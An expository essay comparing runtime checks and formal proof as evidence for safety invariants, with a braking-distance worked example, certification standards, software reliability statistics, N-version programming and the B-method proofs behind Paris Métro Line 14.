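# Runtime Checks and Formal Proof as Evidence for Safety Invariants in Safety-Critical Software and AI

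## What a runtime check shows, what a proof shows, and what certifiers ask for

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill people, wreck property or damage the environment. It flies airliners, keeps trains apart and shuts down reactors. Much of what engineers need from it can be stated as safety invariants, conditions that must hold in every state the system reaches. For example, the doors of a moving train must stay locked, and two aircraft flying in formation must never come within 30 metres of each other. An invariant applies for as long as the system is in service, so a single bad state in thirty years violates it.

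Engineers can test whether a program keeps its invariant by running it on chosen inputs before it enters service and looking at the results. Each of these trial runs is a release test. They can also build the test into the product, so that the software evaluates the invariant while it is in use. This is a runtime check, and a component that carries out runtime checks on another component is a monitor. Some runtime checks only write to a log. When a check triggers an action that blocks, replaces or corrects the unsafe behaviour, the check and the action together are runtime enforcement.

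A formal proof is a machine-checkable argument, made without running the program, that a model or program meets its specification on every execution the assumptions allow. The specification states precisely what the software must do or never do. The assumptions are statements about hardware, inputs or surroundings that the proof takes as given. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, gives the classical pattern, in which a proof shows that if a condition ψ holds at the start and the system S runs, then S finishes in a state where φ holds. Most control software is not meant to finish, so a proof of a safety invariant must show that φ holds in every state during the run.

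People mix up release tests and runtime checks, partly because one line of code can serve as both. A programmer who writes "assert gap > 0" gets a release test whenever the test team runs the program on inputs it has chosen, and a runtime check whenever a customer runs it on the inputs that arise in use. The European standard for railway software, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), lists a technique that needs both. During licensing, the developers record the paths that executions take through the code. In service, the software compares its current path with the recorded ones before it outputs anything, and takes a safety action if the path is new.

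The same standard describes both assertion checking and formal proof as placing a pre-condition before a stretch of code and a post-condition after it. With assertion checking, the program evaluates the two conditions as it runs and stops with an error if one fails. With a proof, an engineer uses rules of logic to show that whenever the pre-condition holds, the code terminates and the post-condition holds afterward.

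### Forty-one metres from a wall

For example, a vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h). It brakes at b = 5 m/s² and can accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s². Its controller reads the sensors and sets an acceleration every T = 0.2 s, and holds it until the next reading. To avoid a collision, the gap d between the vehicle and the obstacle must never fall below zero.

A runtime check that tests only whether the vehicle has hit something can't prevent a crash, because it fails only after the crash has happened. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the constraint because it hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer avoid the crash. They call all the states that satisfy the constraint the constraint set. The safe set is a smaller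 set of these states that the system, under its controller, never leaves once it is inside.

The obvious repair is to compare the gap with the distance the vehicle needs to stop:

v²/(2b) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m

Suppose the controller checks this at every reading and, if the gap is larger, lets the planner (the part that decides how to drive) choose any available acceleration. At 41 m the check passes. In the worst case the planner chooses full acceleration, and the vehicle covers 4 + 0.04 = 4.04 m over the next 0.2 s. At the next reading the gap is 36.96 m and the speed is 20.4 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.4²/10 = 41.6 m. The check now correctly fails, but too late, because the gap is 4.7 m too short. Even with the brakes fully on, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 6.8 m/s, about 25 km/h.

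The check did exactly what its programmer wrote. Its condition is even the right one to want at all times: a vehicle with less than its braking distance in front of it will crash. But the controller used the condition to license another 0.2 s of driving, and for that it has to look 0.2 s ahead. The gap must cover the distance travelled during one cycle of full acceleration, and then the braking distance from the higher speed:

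d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

With the numbers above, that is 4 + 0.04 + 41.616, or about 45.7 m. Under this rule, the vehicle at 41 m brakes immediately and stops with a metre to spare.

Designers of self-driving cars know the formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules meant to be precise enough for formal proof. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines a following distance as safe if the rear car can accelerate as hard as possible for its whole response time, then brake at its guaranteed minimum rate, and still miss a front car that brakes as hard as it can. The full formula, as written in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), also subtracts the front car's braking distance. That distance is zero for a stationary obstacle, which leaves the threshold above.

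The required starting distance includes no margin either. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) shows for two cars that any smaller distance can lead to a collision. Here, a threshold of 45.6 m would leave the vehicle six centimetres short.

### Why the corrected rule works forever

The corrected controller follows one rule. If the gap is at least the threshold, the planner may choose any acceleration up to A for the next cycle. If the gap is smaller, the vehicle brakes at b. The claim is that this condition, call it I, then holds in every state the vehicle reaches:

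d ≥ v²/(2b)

The proof is by induction over cycles. For the base case, we assume that the vehicle starts with at least its braking distance in front of it. For the inductive step, we assume that I holds at some reading and consider the controller's two possible actions.

*If the gap is at least the threshold*, the vehicle covers at most vT + AT²/2 during the cycle and ends up no faster than v + AT. Subtracting that distance from the threshold leaves at least (v + AT)²/(2b), which is enough to stop from the new speed, so the invariant I holds at the next reading. It also holds at every instant in between, because replacing T with a shorter time t makes every term smaller.

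*The gap is below the threshold.* The vehicle brakes. After t seconds it has covered vt − bt²/2, and its speed is v − bt. The braking distance from that speed is

(v − bt)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) − (vt − bt²/2)

so the gap and the braking distance have shrunk by the same amount, and I survives. If the vehicle comes to rest before the cycle ends, it has used exactly v²/(2b) metres, which by assumption it had.

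That covers everything the controller can do, so the invariant I holds at every reading. A braking distance is never negative, so the gap is never negative either. In the worst case, the vehicle stops with its bumper touching the wall.

No amount of test driving can establish that result. The proof does so without listing the runs, because it needs to consider only the worst choice within one cycle. The published proofs have the same structure. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) identifies the two worst choices, a follower that accelerates at its limit for the full response time and a leader that brakes at its limit throughout, and uses them to bound every other case. *Slow Down, Move Over* bases its proof on a loop invariant, a condition like I that still holds after each pass through the program's cycle.

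The controller that the induction shows to be safe relies on a runtime check, the comparison with 45.7 m, and the proof would fail without it. The dispute between checks and proofs is therefore narrower than it sounds. The induction added the right threshold for the check and a reason to trust it.

### Then it rains

On a wet road the vehicle can decelerate at only 3 m/s², but the software still assumes 5 m/s². At a gap of 46 m the check passes and the planner accelerates for one cycle, which leaves the vehicle travelling at 20.4 m/s with 41.96 m remaining. Stopping from that speed at 3 m/s² takes 69.4 m, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at 12.8 m/s (46 km/h) despite braking as hard as it can. This is nearly twice the speed of the crash that the naive check allowed.

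The theorem is still true when the road is no longer dry, but it applies only to vehicles that brake at 5 m/s², and this vehicle no longer does. The braking step of the proof therefore fails for this vehicle. For each metre it travels with the brakes on, the gap shrinks by a metre, while the braking distance in the software's formula shrinks by only 60 centimetres. The margin shrinks as a result, but this doesn't show up in the program's calculations until the gap is already too small.

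Hobbs and colleagues note that real systems deviate from their models, and that significant deviations invalidate guarantees derived from the model. Their remedy is to build the uncertainty into the model. An engineer could redo the induction with b = 3, but the threshold would then be 73.4 m, and the vehicle would have to keep that distance on dry days too. For ice at 1 m/s², the threshold would be 212 m. At some point the engineer stops accounting for worse conditions and writes down an assumption. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) rederives the safe distance term by term and examines how physical variability affects a proof of safety.

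### The argument, and the first reply to it

The argument examined here is that, where a failure would be catastrophic, certifiers should require proof that an invariant holds and not accept runtime checks alone. The reasoning is that a runtime check reports on the current execution and may fire too late for any action to help, while a proof covers every execution its assumptions allow, including those nobody thought of.

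*The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), on software that is itself a medical device, makes a related argument about release tests. It says developers can test invariants to some extent with unit tests, coverage testing and fuzzing (feeding a program masses of generated inputs), but that none of this proves safety with certainty. This is true of release tests because they only sample the possible states. A runtime check in every cycle doesn't sample in that sense, because it evaluates each state the controller actually reads, in every vehicle, for as long as the product is in use. No test campaign covers nearly as much. The runtime check was still inadequate at 41 m because, although it evaluated the current state correctly, it was already too late by then.

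The first reply in defense of runtime checks is that they run on the real system, so they can check the assumptions a proof relies on. On the wet road, a monitor can compare the braking the controller orders with the braking the wheels deliver. If one cycle of full braking should reduce the speed by 1.0 m/s but reduces it by only 0.6, the monitor detects that the proof's assumption is false on this road today, which no proof finished before delivery could have done.

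A proof can leave out many things besides brakes. In *The Use of Formal Methods*, Ladkin imagines an engineer who specifies a system in formal logic and proves that the design meets its requirements. Ladkin then lists ways the product can still be bad. The requirements may have missed a critical situation, or the developers may have changed the design after the proof. The code generator may have a fault, the compiler may produce object code that behaves subtly differently from the source, and somebody may have altered the processor's microcode. A runtime check on the finished product runs after all of these faults could have been introduced.

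The value of this reply depends on when the monitor detects that the assumption is false. If the first hard braking of the day comes at 46 m and the vehicle needs 67 m to stop, it crashes, and the monitor only records why. If the braking comes far enough back, the controller can switch to the 73.4 m threshold and the vehicle stops in time. Like a check on the invariant, a check on an assumption can fire too late, so someone has to work out in advance how early it must fire.

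The second limit, which arithmetic does not fix, is that the monitor has only a sensor reading, not the true gap. If the radar is off by two metres, the check can give the wrong result even when its threshold is correct. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, names the lack of ground truth at run time as the main limitation of monitoring. In the same passage, it also criticises the alternatives, because testing and simulation give no formal guarantees and formal verification has serious scalability problems.

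Some of the numbers in a check are measured, such as the 5 m/s² deceleration, which came from a test track. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how developers calibrate a monitor's thresholds by testing. It classes the result as empirical operating evidence, which complements verified monitor logic but is not a formal guarantee. A theorem gives the formula for the 45.7 m threshold, but its value also depends on measurements from a day of braking trials.

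Both methods also need somebody to have stated the right condition, because a check can pass and a proof can succeed even when the invariant is wrong. Goodloe notes that a monitor can test whether an autopilot has stayed inside a defined area but cannot test whether an image classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat, because nobody can write down what correct recognition would mean. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes checking proofs while a system runs, but acknowledges that a checked step neither supplies a legitimate specification nor establishes the step's assumptions about its environment.

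### What the strictest regimes demand

A developer seeking approval submits evidence to a certifier and gets certification credit for each piece the certifier accepts as meeting a required objective. The certifier expects more rigour at higher assurance levels, which safety standards set according to how bad a failure would be. Aviation grades software from DAL A, the strictest, to DAL E. Industry and the railways use safety integrity levels, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, instead uses levels EAL1 to EAL7 to grade how deeply evaluators examine a product.

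| Regime at its strictest level | Formal proof | Release tests |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, EAL7 | Requires it, for the security policy model and the high-level design | Requires them; the evaluators repeat all of the developer's tests |
| IEC 61508-3, SIL 4 (industrial systems) | Highly recommends it; a developer who omits it must justify the omission | Makes them the main method of validation |
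| EN 50716, SIL 3 and 4 (railways) | Highly recommends it, and accepts static analysis instead | Makes them mandatory, and expects measured code coverage |
| DO-178C, Level A, with DO-333 (airborne software) | Accepts it in place of some reviews and tests | Requires them, to MC/DC coverage |

Only EAL7 requires proof. The two SIL-based standards recommend it, and the aviation guidance accepts it as an option. All four call for release tests regardless of the developer's other evidence.

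The only certification regime that requires proof covers security rather than safety. The developer must give a formal model of the security policy, prove that the model allows no insecure state, and prove that the formal high-level design corresponds to the formal specification, but does not have to formally verify the source code.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, from which several industries derive their own. The current edition is IEC (2010). According to LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, the standard makes no recommendation on formal proof at safety integrity level (SIL) 1, recommends it at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4, the level for functions that must fail dangerously less than once in a hundred million hours. An annex to the standard sorts evidence into three grades of rigour. According to the assessors' guide, The 61508 Association's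 *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), the top grade requires objective, systematic reasoning that the software has the required property, and the annex gives formal proof as an example. For SIL 4 the annex calls for the "highest rigour available". But the annex is guidance, and the binding text makes testing the main means of validation at every level. The guide adds that testing may play a supporting role where automatic proof has validated a formal design model.

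Elsewhere the 2010 standard highly recommends "formal methods", and Ladkin objects that this names no technique. A company has arguably used formal methods if a summer intern learns a theorem prover on the job and proves something about the design, or if a trusted tool generates code from a design in UML, a diagram notation without a single precise meaning. Neither case establishes much about the software. He proposes that assessors ask about specific tasks instead, and lists 26 that he drew up with a group of software engineers. The last is the synthesis of runtime monitors. IEC has moved some way towards his position. A specification it issued in 2024 covers mathematical and logical techniques for establishing exact properties of software. The third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), refers to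 that specification and clarifies the requirements on formal methods throughout. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026.

On the railways, EN 50716 has replaced EN 50128, and national bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. EN 50716 highly recommends formal proof at SIL 3 and 4, but a supplier can use static analysis instead (examining the code without running it, for instance by tracing its data flow), as long as either technique is combined with dynamic testing and code coverage. The assessor must accept the supplier's choice and check only that it was applied correctly. The standard's introduction also acknowledges that nobody knows how to prove fairly complex safety software free of faults, especially faults in its specification and design.

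At SIL 3 and 4, the CENELEC railway standard highly recommends assertions in the running code and recommends a safety bag, a separate monitor that keeps the main computer from doing anything unsafe. Both are in the table for software architecture, which lists things a supplier may build. Proof, static analysis and testing are in the table for analysis and testing, which lists ways to check whether the software is correct. An assertion is therefore part of the product, and the supplier must still provide evidence that the product, including the assertion, works.

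DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA, is the guidance that airliner makers follow to show that their software meets the rules. It calls for tests derived from the requirements and a measurement of how thoroughly those tests exercise the code. Level A software is measured by modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression that controls the program, and a condition is one of its indivisible parts. The tests must invoke every entry and exit point, make every decision and every condition both true and false, and show that each condition can change the decision by itself. For "brake if the gap is too small or the sensor has failed", three tests are enough: one with neither condition true, one with only the gap too small, and one with only the sensor failed. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests,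 while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ.

The faulty 40 m check is one decision with one condition, so a test at 50 m, where the vehicle may drive on, and a test at 30 m, where it must brake, give complete MC/DC coverage. The faulty check passes both tests, as would the corrected version. Coverage measures which parts of the code the tests reached, so it cannot reveal that an acceleration term is missing. A tester working from the correct requirement would probably try 45 m and find the fault, but if the requirement itself contained the 40 m rule, the tester would only confirm that the code follows it.

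DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use formal analysis to meet objectives that would otherwise require reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when the property may be false, and the applicant must justify every assumption. MC/DC coverage cannot be measured without test runs, so an applicant who replaces tests with proof must show by other means that the analysis covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or superfluous parts. Some tests on the target computer are still necessary, because a proof about source code does not cover the hardware. Goodloe reports that applicants in aviation increasingly earn certification credit with tools based on formal methods. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe formal methods as a recognised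 supplement at the highest levels across aviation, industry and cars.

DO-178C also covers runtime checks, which it calls safety monitoring. If a monitor guards a function against a particular dangerous failure, the developer may build the function to a lower software level, based on the effect of losing the function. The monitor must then meet the level set by the worst failure it guards against. If that failure is catastrophic, the monitor is Level A software, and the applicant must supply the Level A evidence for the monitor instead of the function.

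## Airliner software: one failure in a billion hours

In aviation, a failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires such a condition to be "extremely improbable". Its guidance defines this as an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, which is at most about one occurrence in a billion hours.

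### Concorde's arithmetic

The figure dates from the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all of Concorde's systems together should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. It proved impractical to confirm that total by analysing every hazard, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowed rate equally among them, giving each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept the values since.

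The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that a failure exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of happening in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, which implies about 10⁸ flight hours. *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* (Rushby) puts the life of a whole aircraft type nearer 10⁹ hours, over which the same failure would have a 63% chance of happening at least once. The FAA's definition in words is stricter, because it describes a condition that nobody expects to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of the type. So the FAA refuses to accept the number on its own where experience suggests that the failure can happen. It also bars designs in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, almost regardless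 of how unlikely that failure is.

The numbers cover only what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" causes. A relay or a pump breaks at a rate that engineers can measure on other relays and pumps. A program doesn't wear out, and a mistake in its design is present in every copy from the first day. The guidance classes such mistakes as errors, not failures. Because nobody can test every state of a complex system, applicants may address errors through development assurance, a planned programme of reviews, tests and analysis. Airliner software therefore has an assurance level but no measured failure rate. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting one because "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. IEC 61508, by contrast, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating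 software at SIL 4, though it acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software from the 10⁻⁹ figure when engineers apply it to everything around the software. They argue that if the figure came from a real analysis of the risk, it has to cover design faults too. They interpret the aviation position as an admission that the software needs a very low failure probability, that nobody can demonstrate that it has one, and that certifiers settle for evidence of good practice, which falls far short of showing it.

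### Three billion hours without a failure

Software can be described by a failure rate, even though a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, because its inputs are unpredictable. They vary with weather, traffic and pilots, and occasionally one triggers a fault. If that happens at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt).

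A tester who wants 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹ must run the program for so long that, if λ were at the limit, a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/λ = 3.0/10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

Three billion hours of testing is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night. Reaching 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours. Both figures assume that the program never fails. If it fails once and the programmers repair it, they have a new program, and a bad repair can make things worse by any amount.

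In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA worked through the same problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A single unit on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would reduce the average time to the first failure to 114 years, but they note that fault-tolerant systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten.

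Engineers usually repair a program as they test it, and reliability growth models extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures. Butler and Finelli fitted one of these models to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight-control program that reads its inputs ten times a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the ten-hour target. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and waiting for the 23rd to cause a failure would take another 340,000 years. Testing tends to reveal frequent faults early, so the faults that remain are rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of execution.

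Testing can take less time for a program that gets few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time would be 1.3 years if a system received one input a day and testers could run each in a tenth of a second. Flight control software gets inputs far more often, but some other systems get them infrequently. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that where they can, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

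Littlewood and Strigini also asked how far a clean record predicts the future. They used Bayes' theorem, which turns an observer's belief before the test into a belief after it. Two numbers, a and b, describe the prior belief about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

For an observer with no prior opinion (a = 1, b = 0) this becomes t₀/(t₀ + t), so a program that has run without failure for some time has a 50:50 chance of running without failure for as long again. If the program has had 10⁵ hours of testing before entering service, as Rushby supposes, its chance of running a further 10⁹ hours without failure is one in ten thousand.

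The formula also shows how little the test adds to a strong prior belief. When a = 1, the median time to the next failure is b + t₀, so the test raises the median only by its own length. An observer who tests for a thousand hours and ends with a median of a million hours must have started with a median of 999,000 hours.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, are more optimistic about statistics. They want AI regulators to set an acceptable failure probability, as in aviation, and developers to use a statistical tool to verify that their systems meet it. The tool makes small random changes to an input, records the neural network's confidence in its most likely wrong answer, fits a normal curve to the results and calculates the chance that this confidence crosses a threshold. A modest sample can yield a tiny probability because the curve extends far beyond the data. But the shape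 of the curve's tail is an assumption, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that it does not hold in every domain. They also cite the 10⁻⁹ figure for flight control as evidence that complex systems can have verifiable thresholds, but aviation has never verified that figure by measurement for the software in those systems.

### Three programs and a vote

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. Several versions together might reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour even though testing can't establish that rate for a single program. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions each run once per second and fail on one execution in a million, a rate that a tester could establish in about five weeks. The majority output can be wrong only if at least two versions fail on the same execution. If they fail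 independently, that happens about three times in 10¹² executions, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the joint failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on average on only 0.07% of inputs, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

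This can happen even if the teams did not copy from each other because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others. For example, suppose one input in a thousand is hard, and each version independently fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 10,000. Multiplying the two versions' failure rates predicts one joint failure in 100 million inputs, but the true rate is one in 100,000.

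In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They generated 69 programs from 23 models in three languages, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that encloses them. Changing the language or the vendor did not eliminate the mistake.

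Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a trio, and about two thirds of the possible trios never failed. That is a good reason to use voting, but it falls far short of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, since a million inputs at ten per second is only 28 hours of flight. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, because two versions that share a mistake outvote a correct one.

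A bigger experiment would not establish whether versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A test lasting 100 years would most likely see no joint failure. The experimenters would conclude that the versions were independent and estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when it is about 10⁻⁷. Knight and Leveson could refute independence because their versions failed together often enough to count, but experiments can't confirm it at the low failure rates an airliner requires. The same limit applies to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which compares twelve models on 224 programming problems.

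### A monitor with a clean record

A monitor is software too, so years of good behaviour in trials provide as little evidence about it as about any other program. The 40 m braking check would have shown no failures in any trial where no vehicle accelerated hard just outside 40 m.

A monitor has to work only when the function it guards goes wrong, but this doesn't shorten the testing. Suppose that a flight function does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours. To keep missed events down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor may miss at most one in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence requires it to catch about 300,000 dangerous events in a row. At one every 10,000 hours, collecting that many takes 3 billion hours, the same as before.

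Testers can shorten this by staging the dangerous events in a simulator, where 300,000 of them might take days. This is the slow-system case from Butler and Finelli's calculation, and it is a real advantage of monitors. But the result is valid only if the staged events resemble the real ones in kind and in proportion. Testers stage the emergencies they have thought of, and the fault that defeats the monitor may arise in a situation that neither its designers nor the function's designers foresaw, which is the hard-input problem again.

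### Software with nothing wrong in it

There is a serious reply to all this, and part of it comes from Littlewood and Strigini themselves, with colleagues at City University in London. A test estimates how often a program fails. But a program with no faults has a failure rate of zero, for a billion hours or any other period, and an assessor can have a reasoned degree of belief that a particular program is one of these. Rushby calls this probability p_nf, for "nonfaulty". If p_F|f is the chance that a faulty program fails on any one demand (an hour of flight, say), then the probability of surviving n independent demands is

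p_srv(n) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − p_F|f)ⁿ

The first term doesn't depend on n. If scrutiny of the design and code justifies a p_nf of 0.9, the program has at least a 90% chance of running for the entire life of the aircraft type without failing. That chance was one in ten thousand for the observer with no prior opinion and 10⁵ hours of tests.

The second term covers the case where there is a fault. It shrinks as n grows, and over a billion hours it is close to zero unless the fault causes failures extremely rarely. Rushby wants to keep the term because, among ten aircraft types with a p_nf of 0.9, we would expect one to be faulty. Failure-free experience raises the term, because every hour without a failure is evidence that any remaining fault seldom shows itself. The size of the increase depends on what the assessor believed about p_F|f beforehand, which is hard to justify to a certifier,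 but mathematicians can calculate the worst possible belief and use that. Rushby reports that, for p_nf above 0.9, the second term is then well above zero if the failure-free experience exceeds a tenth of n.

In the worst case, with p_nf at 0.9, a type that has flown a tenth of its life without failure has a 93% chance of completing the rest without failure, compared with 90% before its first flight. Halfway through its life, that worst-case chance is 97%. These gains are useful, but a tenth of 10⁹ hours is 10⁸ hours, more than any flight-test programme could supply.

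Rushby's answer is to build confidence in stages. Only a few aircraft of a new type enter service at first, so the certifier needs confidence only for the first six months or so, and flight tests can provide that. Experience from those six months supports a prediction for the next six, when more aircraft are flying. If a problem appears, the regulator can ground the fleet while engineers fix the problem, as happened with the Boeing 787.

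This is a sensible way to introduce an aircraft. The stages control how many aircraft are flying on the basis of each prediction, but they do not change the chance that the type has a fault, and a fault may still appear in year 15. Because the evidence comes from flights with passengers on board, the scheme works best when a fault causes a less serious incident before it kills anyone. A repair also changes the program, so the hours flown before it only partly count as evidence about the new version.

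### Where the 90% comes from

The argument now depends on p_nf, which might be estimated from a developer's past record. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed n times out of n should expect the next success with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.9 after eight successes. This is hard to apply to software because nobody can observe that a program has no faults, only that it hasn't failed yet, and nobody has a good measure of how similar a new program is to the previous eight. The Bell telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly met their target of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

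Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash on record has been attributed to a failure of software developed under DO-178, but this is true only if "failure" excludes software that behaves as specified. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor, as its designers had specified. To be meaningful to passengers, p_nf must therefore also cover faults in the specification.

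The alternative to statistics is expert judgement. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect it to remain important, because much of the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge rather than chance. But the judgement has to be very good to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. If an assessor is 99% sure that a program has no faults but knows nothing about how a faulty version would behave, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is one in a hundred.

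A formal proof is the best single reason to raise p_nf, since it rules out a whole class of faults without waiting for any of them to appear. It doesn't raise p_nf to 1, because the people or tools producing a proof can make mistakes, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, and the gaps between proof and product that Ladkin lists remain. Suppose an assessor is 98% sure of each of four things: the specification is right, the assumptions will hold in service, the proof tool is sound, and the compiled program matches the one in the proof. If the doubts are independent, p_nf is about 0.92. Better tools can bring the last two close to certainty, leaving doubt mainly about the specification and the assumptions. A cautious assessor would count every violation of an assumption as a failure, so violations would also have to stay within the 10⁻⁹ limit.

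Experiments also cannot show that proved programs reach that level. Butler and Finelli say that the choice between formal verification and fault tolerance must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning that no experiment has tested. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of none for which it already did. Engineers have since proved properties of working railway and aircraft software, but the case for giving those programs a high p_nf still rests on arguments about how the proofs were made and what they cover.

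Rushby would apply that argument to monitors because it is easiest to make for something small. The main system might be a neural network with no written requirements, so there is nothing to prove it against. A monitor can have explicit rules, such as when the wheels must be up or down, and checking them is much simpler than flying the aircraft. Its p_nf could then be high enough to lower the failure rate of the whole system, by a product rule best known from reactor protection. The proof would have to cover false alarms as well as missed emergencies, because a monitor could avoid missing any emergency by intervening on every flight. Rushby calls false alarms a danger as well as a nuisance.

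## The Paris Métro and Airbus: proof in place of unit tests

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened without drivers on 15 October 1998. Pelhate (2001), writing in *B* for the operator, RATP, reported that it had 19 trains and seven stations, and that trains could follow each other 85 seconds apart. The software that keeps the trains apart is a standard example of formal proof in industry. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* cites it as a case where "proof replaced unit testing entirely" and the developers have reported no faults since the opening. A unit test is a release test of one function or module on its own, unlike an integration test, which runs several parts together.

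RATP turned to proof because of trouble with an earlier system, SACEM, which supervises train speeds on the RER A regional line. SACEM was RATP's first computerised train protection system and had more than 60,000 lines of code. Before it entered service, the engineers could not tell whether they had tested it enough. With the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial, they wrote a formal model of the existing code and tried to prove it safe. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that this exposed about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the developers corrected before the system opened in 1989. Pelhate adds that the work delayed the opening by a year. Those scenarios are stronger evidence for proof than a clean record afterwards, because they show that proof found real faults.

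### From sets to Ada

For Line 14, RATP wanted the proof to come before the code. The developers used Abrial's B method, writing the specification and the program in one mathematical language and proving every step from specification to program.

A B development starts with an abstract machine, which consists of some data, the properties the data must always have, and the operations that may change it. Suppose a line consists of track sections, and pos(t) is the section that train t occupies. The invariant is that two different trains are never in the same section:

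t ≠ u ⇒ pos(t) ≠ pos(u)

The operation enter(t, s) moves train t into section s, with the precondition that no other train is in s. The supporting tool, Atelier B, generates a proof obligation, a formula that the developers must prove before they can treat the step as correct. Here the obligation is that if the invariant and the precondition hold, the invariant still holds once pos(t) equals s. This is easy to prove, because only t has moved and s contained no other train. If the developers had left out the precondition, the obligation would be false, so nobody could prove it.

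A real program might instead keep a table called busy, with one true-or-false entry per section. Replacing the abstract data with data closer to what a computer stores is called refinement. The developer states how the two versions correspond (busy(s) is true exactly when some train is in s), and the tool generates obligations to show that every operation preserves the correspondence. If the programmer forgets to mark the new section as busy, one of those obligations is false, and the developer finds the mistake before any Ada code exists.

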